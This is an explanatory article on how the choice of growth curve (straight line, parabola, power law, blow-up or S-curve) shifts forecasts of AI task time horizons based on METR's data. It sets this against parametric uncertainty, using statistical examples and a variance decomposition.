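# Structural and parametric uncertainty in AI capability forecasts: how much depends on the growth curve

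## What are parametric and structural uncertainty in a capability forecast?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability often extrapolate from past systems. A forecaster fits a curve to measurements of those systems and reads off the crossing date, the date on which the curve passes a chosen level. *Parametric uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers in the curve, such as its slope, assuming the curve is of the right kind. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the kind of curve, such as whether growth follows a straight line, speeds up or levels off. The error bars around a forecast usually cover only parametric uncertainty.

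A forecast from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, illustrates the difference. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a six-year trend and extended it to estimate when AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a month (167 working hours). Their central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, which is narrow for an event some four years off. But they warn in the figure's caption that the plot does not account for future changes in the trend or for external validity (whether results on test tasks carry over to real work), and that most of their uncertainty comes from these two sources. Future changes in the trend are a structural uncertainty, while external validity is a separate problem because it concerns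 what the measurements mean rather than which curve fits them.

The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main authors gave the straight-line date as 2030.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

The vertical axis shows the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is a measure of task difficulty rather than of how long the system works, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

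The researchers first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to measure how long they take humans. The shortest take a second or two, such as identifying which of four files probably contains a password, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (an average that suits times differing by multiples). The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

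Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Systems succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, and for each system the researchers fitted a curve to that decline:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve to each system's results gives $h$ and $\beta$, where $\beta$ is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For OpenAI's o1, $h$ was about 39 minutes.

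A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

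The last step is to plot the horizons by release date. They run from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, so on an ordinary axis the early systems would all sit near zero. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling takes up the same space, whether it is from two seconds to four or from one hour to two. Anything that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line, and the slope of the line determines the *doubling time*. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the log horizon and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

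The paper's worked example extends o1's 39-minute horizon to 167 hours, which takes about eight doublings. At the example's 218 days per doubling, that is 4.8 years. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years, whereas halving o1's measured horizon would add only one doubling, or about 0.6 years. The slope of the line therefore affects the date far more than its height. At the two ends of the published interval for the doubling time, the same eight doublings take 3.6 and 5.3 years. This range is a simple example of parametric uncertainty, because the trend remains a straight line and only its slope changes.

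The arithmetic also shows why a forecast can be fairly narrow even when the measurements behind it are very imprecise. METR's January 2026 note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But much of that error is common to all systems. If the sampled tasks had been harder, every system's horizon would be lower, so the trend line would shift down but its slope would change little.

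### What the two-year interval contains

Kwa and colleagues obtained their range of dates by varying the data and refitting, 10,000 times for each source of noise. They resampled the tasks, runs and AI systems at random (a bootstrap), varied the weighting of the tasks and some settings of the logistic fit, and multiplied the human times by random errors. Each refit gave a new straight line and a new crossing date, but the method could not produce a curved line.

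One variant, fitted only to systems from 2024 and 2025, comes closer to the structural question. Its line is steeper, and about half the probability falls in late 2026 or 2027. The authors have little confidence in it because it rests on seven systems. It is still a straight line, but anyone who prefers it to the six-year line is in effect assuming that the trend changed around 2024.

A Bayesian forecaster would calculate an interval differently. She begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible slopes that expresses what she believes before seeing the data. The data raise the probability of slopes that fit well and lower the rest, which gives the *posterior*. A 90% *credible interval* is a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability. It differs in meaning from METR's bootstrap interval, but if she has considered only straight lines, it also leaves out the possibility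 that the trend bends. Her prior then gives every bent curve a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

The authors kept the line because it accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon with only two free parameters, and because they judged that, with 12 frontier systems to fit, a richer curve would more likely fit noise than predict well. They discuss what might change the slope, such as new training methods, limits on computing power and the automation of AI research, but say that quantifying these effects is out of scope.

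### The distinction in statistics

*A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, a RAND note by Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), proposed assessing the uncertainty that arises when an analyst builds a model and carrying it through to the final inference or decision. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) wrote a model as a pair, $M = (S, \theta)$. $S$ is the set of structural assumptions, such as the form of a curve, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, which have a meaning only once $S$ is chosen. Draper observed that analysts commonly search the data for a single best structure and then proceed as if they had known it all along. Although the search shows that they were unsure of the structure, the final interval leaves out that uncertainty and is often too narrow.

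Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, thought model uncertainty was likely to be more serious than the kinds of uncertainty that statisticians had studied far more. In the published discussion of Draper's paper, he called the usual practice a "quiet scandal", borrowing the phrase from the statistician Leo Breiman. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, lists the choice of functional form among the sources of model uncertainty in economics and warns that inference from one selected model typically understates uncertainty.

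The space shuttle *Challenger* is the closest of Draper's examples to a capability forecast. It exploded shortly after take-off in January 1986 when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The joints relied on rubber O-rings, which engineers had reason to think were less safe in the cold. The forecast temperature for launch was 31°F (about −1°C), but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F (12°C), so any estimate of the danger had to extend a curve well past the data. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley did this in 1989 with a single logistic curve. They estimated the probability that a given joint would suffer O-ring erosion at 31°F, with a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1.

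Draper repeated the exercise with six structures and gave each the same prior probability. The complementary log-log and probit curves in the table are S-shaped alternatives to the logistic.

| Structure | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Posterior probability of the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve in temperature | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Logistic curve in temperature | 0.90 | 0.29 |
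| Probit curve in temperature | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Logistic, with leak-test pressure added | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Logistic, with squared temperature added | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The first five curves are almost indistinguishable within the range of past launches but diverge at 31°F. Weighting all six by their posterior probabilities left the mean at 0.88 but widened the 90% interval to 0.33–1, and the variance was more than twice that of the logistic curve alone. About 30% of the variance came from disagreement between structures. The one-month forecast requires a similar extrapolation, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the threshold is 167 hours.

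At the reading of Draper's paper, David Cox questioned whether structural uncertainty should be turned into numbers. He recalled a 1988 report on the future incidence of AIDS in England and Wales, which showed the results of 11 models. The choice of model was the largest source of uncertainty, and the report discussed it in two pages of careful prose. Cox asked where the prior probabilities of the models would have come from, and he feared "an air of bogus quantification". Kwa and colleagues in effect took the approach Cox favored, giving an interval for the parameters and discussing the rest in words.

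Readers skip caveats written in prose, and Draper's other example suggests how costly that can be. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford brought together 43 economists and energy experts to project oil prices, using ten econometric models under 12 scenarios. Their report cautioned readers not to treat the reference scenario as a forecast. The ten models' projections for 1986 under that scenario average about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51, in line with other forecasts of the time. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies worldwide had invested $500 billion on the strength of such forecasts.

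Draper then recomputed the distribution with all 12 scenarios and an allowance for ordinary prediction error. Scenarios and models each contributed about 40% of the variance and prediction error the remaining 20%, so the original range had reflected only the 40% that came from the models. The new 90% range, $20 to $92, still excluded $13, which fell just below the 1st percentile. Draper argues that the new distribution made a price of $13 unlikely instead of ruling it out. That seems fair, but the result also shows that adding alternatives helps only to the extent that something close to the truth is among them.

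### Where the border runs

The line between parameter and structure depends partly on how one writes the model, as Draper remarked. His table treats the curve with squared temperature as a separate structure. He could just as well have always included the squared term and treated its coefficient as another unknown parameter, with a value of zero giving the simpler curve.

The same holds for time horizons. The log horizon can be written as a parabola in time, $\log h = a + bt + ct^2$, with the straight line as the special case $c = 0$. If a forecaster lists the line and the parabola as two rival models, the uncertainty about which is right is structural. That uncertainty becomes parametric if she fits only the parabola, and it then affects the credible interval for $c$ and, through it, the interval for the crossing date. Draper calls this approach *continuous model expansion* and often prefers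 it to a list of separate models. METR's straight-line fit is equivalent to a parabola with all the prior probability on $c = 0$.

Rewriting the model in this way usefully brings the doubt into the calculation but does not reduce it. The forecaster now needs a prior for $c$, and if the data contain little information about curvature, the forecast will depend heavily on that prior. A parabola also cannot represent every shape of interest. No value of $c$ makes it flatten out under a ceiling (a negative $c$ makes it peak and then fall) or reach infinity at a definite date. Those shapes remain separate structures until they are included in a broader family of curves.

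The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, shows how much a forecast can depend on one such parameter. Its "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" sets how far growth in the time horizon departs from a steady exponential. According to the January 2026 note from METR, changing this number can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to estimate it from. This uncertainty is formally parametric, but it is really uncertainty about the shape of growth.

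New measurements can also leave both readings open. According to the same note, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR first published its trend, whereas a doubling time of 207 days would give a factor of about 2.5. One forecaster may conclude that the trend line is steeper than she thought, and another that the trend was never a straight line. Both can fit the new points, but their dates will differ more the further they extend their curves towards 167 hours.

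## Which growth curves are used, and what does each one claim?

Let $h$ be the 50% time horizon, $t$ the time in years, and $y = \log_2 h$ the log horizon. Each unit of $y$ is one doubling, so the slope of $y$ against $t$ is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. METR's doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a slope of about 1.76. Growth is superexponential if the slope rises over time, because the doubling time shrinks, and slower than exponential if the slope falls.

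"Linear" in this debate usually means linear in $y$, which is exponential in hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists eight candidate curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its "linear" curve is the one METR calls exponential, and its "exponential" curve, $y = a + be^{ct}$, is doubly exponential in hours. Kwa and colleagues instead name curves by their shape in hours, so the linear curve they report as a poor fit is one in which the horizon grows by the same number of hours every year.

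The table lists the main shapes. Letters other than $h$, $y$ and $t$ are parameters to estimate, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Doubling time | Far future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ | 2 | Constant, $1/b$ | Passes every threshold at a steady rate |
| Parabola, $c > 0$ | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | 3 | Shrinks towards zero | Passes every threshold, finite on every date |
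| Power law | $y = a + bt^k$ | 3 | Shrinks if $k > 1$, lengthens if $k < 1$ | Passes every threshold, finite on every date |
| Finite-time blow-up | $y = a - p\log_2(1 - t/T)$ | 3 | Shrinks to zero at $T$ | Infinite at $T$, undefined afterwards |
| S-curve in hours | $h = K\sigma(s(t - m))$ | 3 | Almost constant at first, then lengthens without limit | Levels off at $K$ |
| S-curve in log horizon | $y = L + (U - L)\,\sigma(s(t - m))$ | 4 | Shrinks until the midpoint, then lengthens without limit | Levels off at $2^U$ |
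| Straight line with a break | Slope $b_1$ before date $\tau$, $b_2$ after it | 4 | Constant on each side of the break | As the straight line, at the later rate |

### Speeding up or slowing down without an end

The parabola is the simplest way to let the trend bend. Its slope is $b + 2ct$, so the number of doublings per year rises by the same amount every year. The blog post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, includes the parabola for its simplicity and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

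A power law can grow faster or slower than an exponential, depending on $k$. With $k = 1.5$, the growth rate rises as the square root of time, so it doubles between year 1 and year 4 but does not double again until year 16. With $k = 0.5$, a horizon that doubled five times in the first four years would need another twelve years for the next five doublings. It would still eventually pass any threshold, so growth slower than exponential does not imply levelling off.

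The shape of a power law depends on which date counts as year zero, because the curve bends most near that point. Epoch AI therefore adds a fourth parameter that shifts the starting date. It also requires an exponent above 1, so its curve can only speed up, whereas the blog post's curve can speed up or slow down.

Epoch AI's list also includes a gentler option, $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$, and the doubly exponential curve mentioned above. The doubly exponential curve's slope grows by a fixed percentage each year, but the horizon remains finite on every date. When $c$ is small, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a straight line over a short period. It is among the richer curves that Kwa and colleagues decided against.

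### How infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario AI 2027, estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". Its superexponential case is the best-known blow-up curve, and was first stated as a verbal rule that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this case a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%. Both gave 10% to a slower case in which each doubling takes 10% more time, and the rest to steady exponential growth.

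Suppose the first doubling takes a time $D$ and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the last, with $r$ below 1. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$S_n = D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots + Dr^{n-1}.$$

Multiplying by $r$ and subtracting cancels everything except the two ends, leaving $S_n - rS_n = D - Dr^n$, so

$$S_n = \frac{D(1 - r^n)}{1 - r}.$$

As $n$ grows, $r^n$ shrinks to zero, and the total approaches

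$$T = \frac{D}{1 - r}.$$

With $D = 4$ months and $r = 0.9$, $T$ is 40 months. The first ten doublings take 26 months, the next ten take nine, and the ten after that take about three. Infinitely many more fit into the remaining seven weeks or so.

To get the horizon as a function of time, set $S_n = t$ and solve for the number of doublings. This gives $r^n = 1 - t/T$. Since $h = h_0 2^n$, where $h_0$ is the starting horizon, the smooth curve through all the doublings is

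$$h = h_0\left(\frac{T}{T - t}\right)^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{\log_2(1/r)}.$$

If $r = 0.5$, then $p = 1$ and the horizon is an ordinary hyperbola, inversely proportional to the time left before $T$. If $r = 0.9$, $p$ is about 6.6, so the curve is a hyperbola raised to that power, and each halving of the time left multiplies the horizon by about 96. Epoch AI's "hyperbolic" curve, $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, instead makes the log of the horizon a hyperbola, so the horizon in hours grows even faster as $t_0$ approaches.

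A parabola can match the start of this process without reaching infinity at a finite date. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, a parabola whose first doubling also takes 4 months and whose second takes 3.6 completes about 15 doublings by month 40. Its horizon is then roughly 10,000 hours, or five working years, and its doubling time is just under two months. By the same month, a straight line with a constant doubling time of 4 months reaches 256 hours, and the blow-up curve reaches infinity.

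In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal drew a similar contrast using METR's time horizons for 80% success. He fitted two curves with three parameters each, one that reaches infinity at a finite date and a parabola in the logarithm of the horizon. Both fitted past data almost equally well, but the first reached infinity by 2030, while the parabola gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

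titotal also pointed out that $T$ depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. At Lifland and Jurkovic's central values, an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a starting horizon of 15 minutes, the blow-up comes after 45 months. Leaving aside the other parts of their model, the curve passes ten working years (about 20,000 hours) after 37 months. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead, it would pass the same threshold only eight months later. A straight line with a 4.5-month doubling time would need more than 13 extra years. A forecaster who adopts this rule is therefore close to choosing the date directly when she chooses $D$ and $r$, and the present level of capability hardly matters.

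The formula gives no usable answer beyond $T$. When titotal entered the year 2030, the formula returned a complex number. As titotal acknowledges, the curve may still work as an approximation over a limited period, and Lifland and Jurkovic use it only up to a threshold.

According to Kwa and colleagues, an infinite horizon would mean that an AI can complete tasks of any length at the chosen success rate, not that its ability is unlimited. They expect a system that could do everything human experts can to have an infinite horizon, which is the main argument for this kind of curve. But that argument does not imply that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or that the reduction is any other fixed proportion.

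### Two kinds of ceiling

Forecasters use "saturating" for two different curves. In one, the horizon itself, measured in hours, follows an S-curve. In the other, the log of the horizon does. Both end in a plateau, because a ceiling on the log horizon is also a ceiling on the horizon, but they approach it very differently.

An S-curve in hours looks exponential at first because of the form of the logistic function,

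$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{1 + e^x}.$$

Well before the midpoint, $x$ is a large negative number, so $e^x$ is tiny, the denominator is almost 1, and $\sigma(x)$ is almost $e^x$. The S-curve is 1% below this exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and only one doubling below at half the ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, the doubling time is only 11% longer than it was at the start. If the ceiling were 167 hours, a forecaster measuring a horizon of 16.7 hours would have to detect a 10% shortfall to tell the curves apart, when the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11.

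*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizons, measured in hours, of 15 of METR's frontier systems. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most hours per month, falls in June 2025. This kind of S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of only a few hours, about what METR had already estimated for Claude Opus 4.5.

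The saturating curve in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is an S-curve in the log horizon, $y$. The model assigns each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task. A ceiling on ability is therefore a ceiling on $y$.

If the ceiling is again 167 hours and the curve starts from a floor of two seconds, about GPT-2's horizon, the horizon can double about 18 times. An S-curve in the log horizon reaches its midpoint after nine doublings, at about 18 minutes, and its doubling time lengthens from then on. An S-curve in hours reaches its midpoint at 83.5 hours, one doubling below the ceiling. A steady doubling time at horizons of several hours would therefore be evidence against an S-curve in the log horizon, but almost no evidence about an S-curve in hours.

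The log version also starts differently, because $y$ grows almost exponentially at first and the hours therefore grow faster than exponentially. Around the midpoint, $y$ is close to a straight line, so the hours grow roughly exponentially. Acceleration alone therefore does not rule out a ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also propose a curve made of several S-curves multiplied together, which represent successive technologies:

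$$h = \gamma_1 B\,(1 + \gamma_2 R)$$

Here $B$ is an S-curve for the base language model and $R$ is an S-curve for reasoning, the training that teaches newer systems to work through a problem step by step before answering. While $R$ is small, the bracket stays near 1 and growth comes from $B$. If $R$ starts rising quickly as $B$ levels off, the product can keep growing roughly exponentially until $R$ also levels off. Exponential growth beyond that point would require a new breakthrough.

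They prove a related result for a simplified product of $k$ S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and stays nearly flat after the last. They describe growth in between as exponential with a shrinking base, and the base shrinks considerably. Each factor adds about one unit to the growth rate until it passes its own inflection point, so the rate falls in steps from $k$ to zero and the log horizon bends downwards throughout. Sustained exponential growth requires factors that start contributing late, as $R$ does, and the simplified product has none.

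### A change of slope, and the meaning of time

A straight line with a break assumes that the doubling time changes once, at date $\tau$, and is constant before and after. The forecast beyond the break is therefore an ordinary exponential at the new rate. Epoch AI uses two versions. In one, an algorithm adds a break to a single line only if this improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. In the other, reasoning and non-reasoning models each get their own line, which allows a jump in level as well as a change of slope. The second version predicted best on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined.

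A parabola fitted to the same acceleration implies that the doubling time will keep shrinking, whereas a line with a break implies that it will stay at its new value. But another break could follow, and a line with enough breaks can approximate any of the other curves.

The formulas so far measure $t$ in calendar time, but some forecasting models do not. Lifland and Jurkovic measure it in months of progress at the 2024 pace. As AI speeds up research, each calendar month contains more of these months of progress, so even the case they call exponential is superexponential in calendar time, as titotal noted.

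AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, also separates the shape of the horizon curve from the speed of research. Slower growth in computing power or the research workforce can make the horizon grow more slowly over calendar time, and automated research can make it grow faster. The developers favor a superexponential horizon curve but let users choose an exponential or subexponential one.

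## How far does a forecast move when only the curve changes?

Suppose the leading AI system has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, and the horizon currently doubles every 4 months. The starting level is realistic, since *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (METR, 2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest horizon of any model at the time. Three forecasters accept both numbers and disagree only about how the doubling time will change. The first expects it to stay at 4 months, the second expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before, and the third expects each to take 10% more.

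They each forecast two crossing dates. The near threshold is METR's working month of 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. The far threshold is 125 working years, or about 250,000 hours, which is 14.35 doublings away. Some forecasters associate it with AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder", an AI that can fully automate coding.

If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the last, the sum from the previous section gives the wait for $n$ doublings:

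$$W = D \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

The formula also works for $r$ above 1, and at $r = 1$ the wait is simply $Dn$.

| Assumption | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time stays at 4 months | 15 months | 57 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 13 months | 31 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 17.5 months | 117 months |
| Doubling time stays at 3.7 months | 14 months | 53 months |
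| Doubling time stays at 5.1 months | 19 months | 73 months |

The last two rows show the parametric uncertainty. Each assumes a doubling time that stays constant over time, set to one end of a 95% credible interval from a reanalysis of METR's data, described below. The wait for the near threshold differs by about five months between these two rows, slightly more than it differs across the three curves. For the far threshold, the difference is 20 months between the two rows and 86 months across the curves. Counting from March 2026, the curves reach the far threshold in October 2028, December 2030 and December 2035.

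### Why the curve matters more at a distance

In the formula, $D$ multiplies everything else. An error of 10% in the current doubling time therefore changes the wait by 10%, whether the threshold is two doublings away or twenty. The effect of $r$ grows with distance because each doubling inherits all the earlier changes. If every doubling is a small fraction $s$ shorter than the last, the whole wait shrinks by a proportion of roughly

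$$\frac{s(n-1)}{2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the approximate change is 14% for 3.8 doublings and 67% for 14.35. The approximation is good for the near threshold but crude for the far one, where the exact changes are a 46% reduction and a 104% increase.

With the numbers in the table, the two spreads are equal after about 4.5 doublings, at a horizon of roughly 270 hours. Measuring the current doubling time better is more useful before that point, after which the forecaster's view of how the doubling time will change matters more.

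The 10% change per doubling is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With a change of only 5%, the wait for the far threshold ranges from 42 to 81 months, a spread still about twice the parametric one. The parametric range is also debatable. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 130.8 days (4.3 months) for systems released since 2023, but 196.5 days (6.5 months) for the whole series since 2019. A constant doubling time of 6.5 months would put the far threshold 93 months away. But choosing between these periods means deciding whether the trend changed, which is a question about the curve.

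Lifland and Jurkovic also treat the current doubling time and how it would change later as separate questions in their forecast. This is sensible because, as the worked example shows, forecasters can agree closely on the current doubling time and on when AI will manage month-long tasks, yet still disagree by seven years about when the Automated Coder will arrive.

The gap between the forecasts looks even larger on a fixed date. After 31 months, the accelerating curve reaches a horizon of 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work. A constant doubling time gives about 2,700 hours (roughly sixteen months), and a lengthening one gives about 800 hours (roughly five months).

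The choice of curve also determines how much an error in the starting horizon matters. METR's January 2026 note puts the usual error bars on a measured horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. If the true starting horizon were 6 hours rather than 12, the extra doubling would delay the far crossing by 4 months if the doubling time is constant, about one month if it shrinks and almost 16 months if it grows.

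### Moss's reanalysis of METR's data

The worked example gives all three curves the same current doubling time. Curves fitted to real data have different current doubling times, because each curve must first pass through the past measurements. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), the source of several curves in the previous section, varies the trajectory shape while keeping the statistical model the same.

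The model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. A student's percentage of correct answers depends on which questions were on the paper, so the theory estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. The probability that system $i$ succeeds at task $j$ is

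$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. The number $a_j$ is the task's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Almost everyone can answer "What is 3×2?", so that question has low discrimination.

Abilities have no natural unit, so Moss ties them to human time. If $x_j$ is the logarithm of the time that task $j$ takes a human, then

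$$b_j = \alpha + \kappa x_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

The first two terms give the average difficulty of tasks of that length, and $\varepsilon_j$ is how much harder or easier this task is than that average. The difference is often large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task that takes humans 4.7 times as long.

Finally, each system's ability follows a trend in its release date $d_i$, with some random variation $u_i$ around it:

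$$\theta_i = f(d_i) + u_i$$

The function $f$ is the trajectory shape. A system has an even chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty when $\theta_i = \alpha + \kappa x$, so its log horizon is $(\theta_i - \alpha)/\kappa$. If ability follows a straight line, the log horizon therefore does too, and the same holds for the other shapes.

Unlike METR, Moss fits the individual systems and the trend together, so uncertainty about the systems carries over into the trend. He also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which METR's model does not do explicitly. Even so, his straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1, almost exactly METR's figure for systems since 2023. The statistical method therefore makes little difference to the straight line, and the dates move because $f$ changes.

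Moss used the newer version of METR's tasks, with results up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. He fitted a straight line, a parabola, a power law and an S-curve in the log horizon, all of which fit the existing measurements about equally well. These are the dates on which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years:

| Curve | One month: mean date | 95% credible interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% credible interval |
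|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Parabola | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| S-curve in log horizon | Almost never crosses | – | Almost never crosses | – |

The thresholds are probably not the same as those in the worked example. Moss does not say how many hours his month has, but the dates suggest a calendar month of about 730 hours. Counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling gives a horizon for December 2025 of 3.6 hours if a month is 730 hours, but only about 50 minutes if it is 167 hours. The first figure is much closer to METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out around then. The two thresholds are about 10.5 doublings apart with either month length, so the comparison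 between the near and far thresholds still holds.

Among the curves that cross each threshold, mean dates differ by up to 10 months for the near threshold and 31 months for the far one. The mean dates from the parabola and the power law fall outside the straight line's 95% interval at both thresholds. A forecaster who reported only the straight line would therefore treat the mean dates from two curves that fit equally well as very unlikely.

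The curves already differ noticeably at one month, partly because they give different estimates of the present. A parabola that bends upwards is steeper at the end of the data than a straight line through the same points, so its current doubling time is shorter. The worked example leaves out this difference. The curved shapes also have wider intervals than the straight line. For the far threshold, their intervals span 44 and 49 months, compared with 28 for the straight line. Each curved shape has an extra parameter for the bend, and a small error in that parameter causes a forecast error that grows quickly beyond the data.

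The S-curve levels off so early that it almost never reaches even a one-month horizon, so it gives no meaningful date to compare. The other three curves reach that horizon two or three years after the data ends.

The same pattern appears when the true curve is known. Lazic and Williams (2021), in *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models*, simulated 100 drug compounds from a known formula and fitted three other curves to them. All three fitted well and gave similar predictions over most of the data, but their predictions diverged when extended to higher values. An average of the three soon had a wider prediction interval than any single curve.

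The exact dates from Moss's model call for some caution, for two reasons. Moss did not test how much his results depend on his priors, although he expects the effect to be small because he has a lot of data. That is plausible for the average slope, but the bend in the curve is harder to estimate, and the distant dates forecast with the parabola and the power law depend on it. The model also assumes that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead, using results for 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to a straight line elsewhere.

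A system can therefore move from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR has no tasks close to a month long, so nobody has measured how difficulty rises up to that length, let alone up to 125 years. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will continue the straight line. Moss's dates depend on extrapolating both how ability grows over time and how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human, but he varied only the first.

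### Dividing the variance between curves and parameters

The table can be turned into a rough estimate of how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of curve. The tool is the *law of total variance*, which divides the variance of a forecast into a part within the models and a part between them. Suppose curve $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives a crossing date with mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$. Let $\bar m$ be the weighted average of the means. Under curve $k$, the expected squared distance of the date from $\bar m$ is $v_k + (m_k - \bar m)^2$. Averaging over the curves gives

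$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \sum_k w_k v_k + \sum_k w_k (m_k - \bar m)^2,$$

where $T$ is the crossing date. The first sum is the within-curve variance and the second is the between-curve variance. Draper's division of the oil-price forecast follows the same principle.

Moss reports 95% intervals, which can be converted to variances by treating each forecast as a normal distribution, whose 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. For the one-month threshold, the straight line's interval is 14 months wide, so its standard deviation is about 3.6 months and its variance is 12.8 squared months. The parabola's variance is 23.5 and the power law's is 26.0. With equal weights on the three curves, the within-curve part of the total variance is the average of these, 20.8.

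The three means are 0, 2 and 10 months after November 2027, with an average of 4. Their squared distances from this average are 16, 4 and 36, and the between-curve part is the average of these, 18.7. The same steps for the far threshold give the second row below.

| Threshold | Within-curve variance | Between-curve variance | Between-curve share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 20.8 | 18.7 | 47% |
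| 125 years | 111 | 180 | 62% |

The choice of curve therefore accounts for about half the variance at one month and about three fifths at 125 years. These shares are approximate because the intervals are asymmetric. At 125 years, for example, the parabola's interval extends 17 months before its mean and 27 months after it.

Dustin and Clarke (2024) explain in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* that if the between-model variance is much larger than the within-model variance, the choice of model matters more than the variability within any one model. They add that the total variance is fixed only for a given set of models, priors and data. A different set of curves gives a different total, so the 62% describes these three curves rather than AI forecasting in general.

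Equal weights are also a choice, and here they give two thirds of the weight to curves that speed up. If the straight line gets half the weight and the other two curves share the rest, the between-curve shares rise slightly, to 53% and 68%. The parabola and the power law give similar dates, so most of the difference in dates is between them and the straight line.

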